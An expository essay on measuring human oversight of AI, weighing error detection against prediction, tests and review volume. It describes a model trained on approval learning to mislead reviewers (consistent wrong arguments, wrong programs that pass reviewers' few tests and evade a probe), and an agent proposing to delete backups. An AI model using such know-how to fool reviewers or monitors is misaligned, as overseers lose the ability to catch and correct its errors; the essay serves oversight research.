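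In the reading task, before training, the model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, for example by arguing first for one option and then for the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Park and colleagues' readers caught contradictions more often than missing steps, so training on approval apparently removed a type of flaw that people are relatively good at finding. In the programming task, wrong programs became harder to read after training, and some passed all of the three to five tests that reviewers wrote. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test.

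The experiment is less general than its title suggests. Both models were small even for 2024. The reading passages were about 5,000 tokens long, which most people would need more than ten minutes to read, so the reviewers had to judge arguments about a text they couldn't finish. The programming reward copied the reviewers' habit of writing a few simple tests, so the trained model's programs unsurprisingly passed simple tests. But hurried reviewers and simple tests are common in practice. When the researchers rewarded truly correct outputs instead, the model misled people far less often.

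Bowkis and colleagues accept that later work corrects most undetected errors in most fields. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether, a substance thought to carry light, after experiments contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues think this process fails for safety assessments, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

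### Are planted errors the wrong errors?

Planted errors may be a poor sample of the errors that matter if those are the ones reviewers miss. In the example with obvious and subtle errors, an experimenter who planted equal numbers of each would still measure a 60% hit rate after the hit rate for real errors had dropped to 37.5%.

Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automatic detector. Other researchers had built a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, and tested it on a model trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained on approval. The two models differed in other ways too, and a probe's failure doesn't show that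 people would fail. Still, a detector that finds planted flaws very well can evidently be almost useless for finding flaws that nobody planted.

AI may also make errors that no experimenter would think to plant. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test of whether another model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The other model could tell from the file name that it was being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't make that mistake, so reviewers who are used to human mistakes might not look for it.

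Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. These errors would still be planted, but the agent would choose ones that are hard to spot. Where slower checks can establish the truth, experimenters can also test people on the model's own errors, as Wen and colleagues did, but they lose the matched clean version that planting provides.

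### Noticing an error and acting on it

A common objection to the original argument is that overseers who notice an error but let it through haven't prevented anything. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, seem to provide evidence for this under the heading "Detection does not imply revision". EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience each scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers told them that EduPanel could be wrong, but not that some scores were planted errors at least two points from its real ones.

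The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted scores and 10% of EduPanel's correct scores. That gives a *d′* of about 1.1, and the researchers report an area under the ROC curve of 0.77. The experts caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of the planted scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

The experts revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted score and 17% of those with a correct one. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that experts often recognise a bad score without changing their rating. But the experts had scored the videos before they saw EduPanel's scores, so an expert who spotted a wrong AI score should usually have left their own rating alone. The harmful response would have been to move towards the planted score, which happened in only 17% of the revisions, or about 11 of 312 ratings.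 The low revision rate shows that these experts were hard to influence, not that they failed to act on errors they noticed.

People who notice a problem may still not act on it. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study leaned towards deploying a model even after they had noticed suspicious things about it. A detection score doesn't measure whether an overseer acts on an error, so a tester should measure this separately by letting people reject an output, pass it on to someone else or stop the system. An organisation can also make the response depend less on the person who noticed the error. Dong and colleagues suggest using an expert's disagreement with the AI as a signal for further review.

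The 44% may be too high, because the researchers dropped planted errors that viewers could spot only with knowledge from outside the video. One of the videos contained a real error of this type. The narrator said DNA is copied in the first stage of meiosis, but it is copied before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but EduPanel flagged it. Overseers will encounter errors like this one, which the test excluded.

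### Plans, forecasts and aims

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists other things the overseer of an AI agent has to do: follow a plan with many steps, foresee its consequences and judge when to step in. Suppose someone tells an agent to free up space on a company's server, and the agent proposes to delete the oldest files, which are the backups. Every statement in the plan is true and every command would work. The overseer has to foresee, before the files are deleted, that the company will need them the next time a disk fails.

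A defender of the argument can reply that a bad plan is also an unsound output. An experimenter could show people 20 plans, some of which would destroy data that the company needs, and record which ones they stop. This detection test would measure prediction along with other skills, and someone who forecasts well but approves a plan that destroys the data would still fail. This reply seems right for plans whose harm everyone would recognise.

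The reply works less well for aims. People can disagree about whether the company should keep customers' records for ten years without anyone having made an error. An experimenter can't score an overseer's objection to an aim without first deciding which aim is right. The moral verdicts in Park and colleagues' study raised the same difficulty.

Error detection also fails when each piece of evidence is sound but the whole is misleading. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each give some reason to think a new AI system is safe, but share an assumption that nobody has noticed. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten will be misleading about once in ten million cases. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they will all be misleading one time in five. A reviewer could check every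 paper, correctly find no errors, and still not know whether the papers share such an assumption.

### Tests instead of readers

Tests and measurements of results may catch an AI system's errors without anyone understanding them, just as engineers can load a bridge with lorries to see whether it holds. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports this objection. They knew which programs were wrong because the problems came with an average of 34 tests each. Reviewers who read the code and wrote a few tests of their own accepted up to 48% of the wrong programs. For programs like these, a company would do better to pay for more tests than to hire better reviewers.

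But a person has to write the tests, and writing one that exposes an error takes some idea of what might go wrong, which requires understanding the problem if not the program. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues' reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the trained model learned to pass tests like those. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers can't list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release will miss some failures. For the dangerous systems that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, a real-world test may cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

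Developers can also add a second checker, a person or another AI system. Amoei and colleagues argue that this helps only to the extent that the checker and the system it checks fail on different cases. They propose that each hospital have its clinicians and a language model diagnose the same cases separately, and then sort the results. They give the following invented example with 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
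|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The model is wrong in 75 cases, and a clinician who judged each case on their own could catch up to 60 of those errors. If the clinician's errors were unrelated to the model's, both would be wrong in only about seven cases, so the clinician could catch 68. The 15 shared errors may occur in cases that are hard for everyone. Human checkers could therefore offer very different amounts of protection against the errors of two equally accurate models, depending on which cases each model gets wrong.

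People and models also tend to make more of the same errors when one sees the other's answer first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first.

If Amoei and colleagues are right, the figure that matters is an overseer's hit rate on errors that every other check misses, not the overall hit rate. Finding 80% of all errors adds nothing to safety if an automatic test would also have found them, whereas finding 20% adds a lot if the tests catch none of those. Measuring this takes many cases. The researchers calculate that a clinician and a model with truly independent errors would pass their proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

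### When there is too much to review

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that AI agents produce plans, actions and reports faster than people can meaningfully review them. If an agent asks for permission 300 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check, the overseer needs ten hours. In practice, people start approving requests without reading them closely, which the researchers call approval fatigue. They also argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that overseers need. They cite decades of research on automation, but their evidence on AI agents in particular is largely early studies and people's own reports.

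One worry is that developers will treat quick approvals as a sign of success. Training would then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make review even harder. This would be the same kind of selection that Wen and colleagues observed, but with more tired reviewers.

Error detection may not matter most when an AI agent produces more output than people can review. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and an overseer has time to check 50. A random 50 would include half a harmful action on average. If the overseer went from catching 69% of the harmful actions they check to catching all of them, they would stop about one more for every 6,500 actions the agent takes. But if an automatic filter put eight of the ten harmful actions among the 50, an overseer who catches 69% would stop five or six. In this case, improving how actions are selected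 for review would prevent far more harm than improving the overseer's ability to detect errors.

The overseer still has to recognise the harmful actions that the filter picks out, and Mitchell and colleagues see a role for human review. They want developers to limit what an agent may do without approval, group related actions so that people can judge them together, and save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. They also want employers to give overseers breaks and rotate them between tasks.

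They also propose that employers insert known errors, which they call canaries, into an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. A miss would lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. So even researchers who are very doubtful about current human oversight want to measure it by error detection. They acknowledge that canaries are a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. Overseers might learn to recognise canaries instead of errors. Canaries would also overstate an overseer's skill if the agent's real mistakes were harder to spot, like the errors in Wen and colleagues' study.

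### A test that could decide

None of these studies measures detection alongside the other abilities in the same people, so they can't show which matters most. A better experiment would give a few hundred people three tests on one AI system, asking them to find planted errors among clean items, predict the system's answers to new questions, and explain how it reaches them. They would then oversee the system for several weeks, with the power to stop or correct it. Slower checks would later establish which outputs had been wrong. Among people with similar knowledge of the subject, the experimenter would see which test score best predicted how many real errors they had stopped without blocking too much correct work.

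| Result | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| Planted-error scores predict best, and the other two scores add little | Error detection is the measure that matters most |
| Prediction scores add a lot to planted-error scores | Overseers also need to foresee consequences |
| High scorers notice real errors but don't stop them | Detection has to come with authority and a reason to act |
| Planted-error scores predict well for an ordinary model but badly for one trained on approval | Planted errors are unlike the errors that survive review |
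| Automatic tests stop nearly everything that the best overseers stop | Outcome checks can replace much of the understanding |
| The scores stop mattering as the number of outputs per hour rises | Choosing what people review matters more than their skill |

More than one of these results could be true, and the answer may differ between fields such as medical advice and computer code. The experiment also works only where slower checks exist. It is easy to run on programming and hardest on the safety research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, where no later check is available and human detection would matter most. As a substitute, they suggest tasks that experts can judge reliably and non-experts can't, with the non-experts acting as overseers and the experts providing the right answers.
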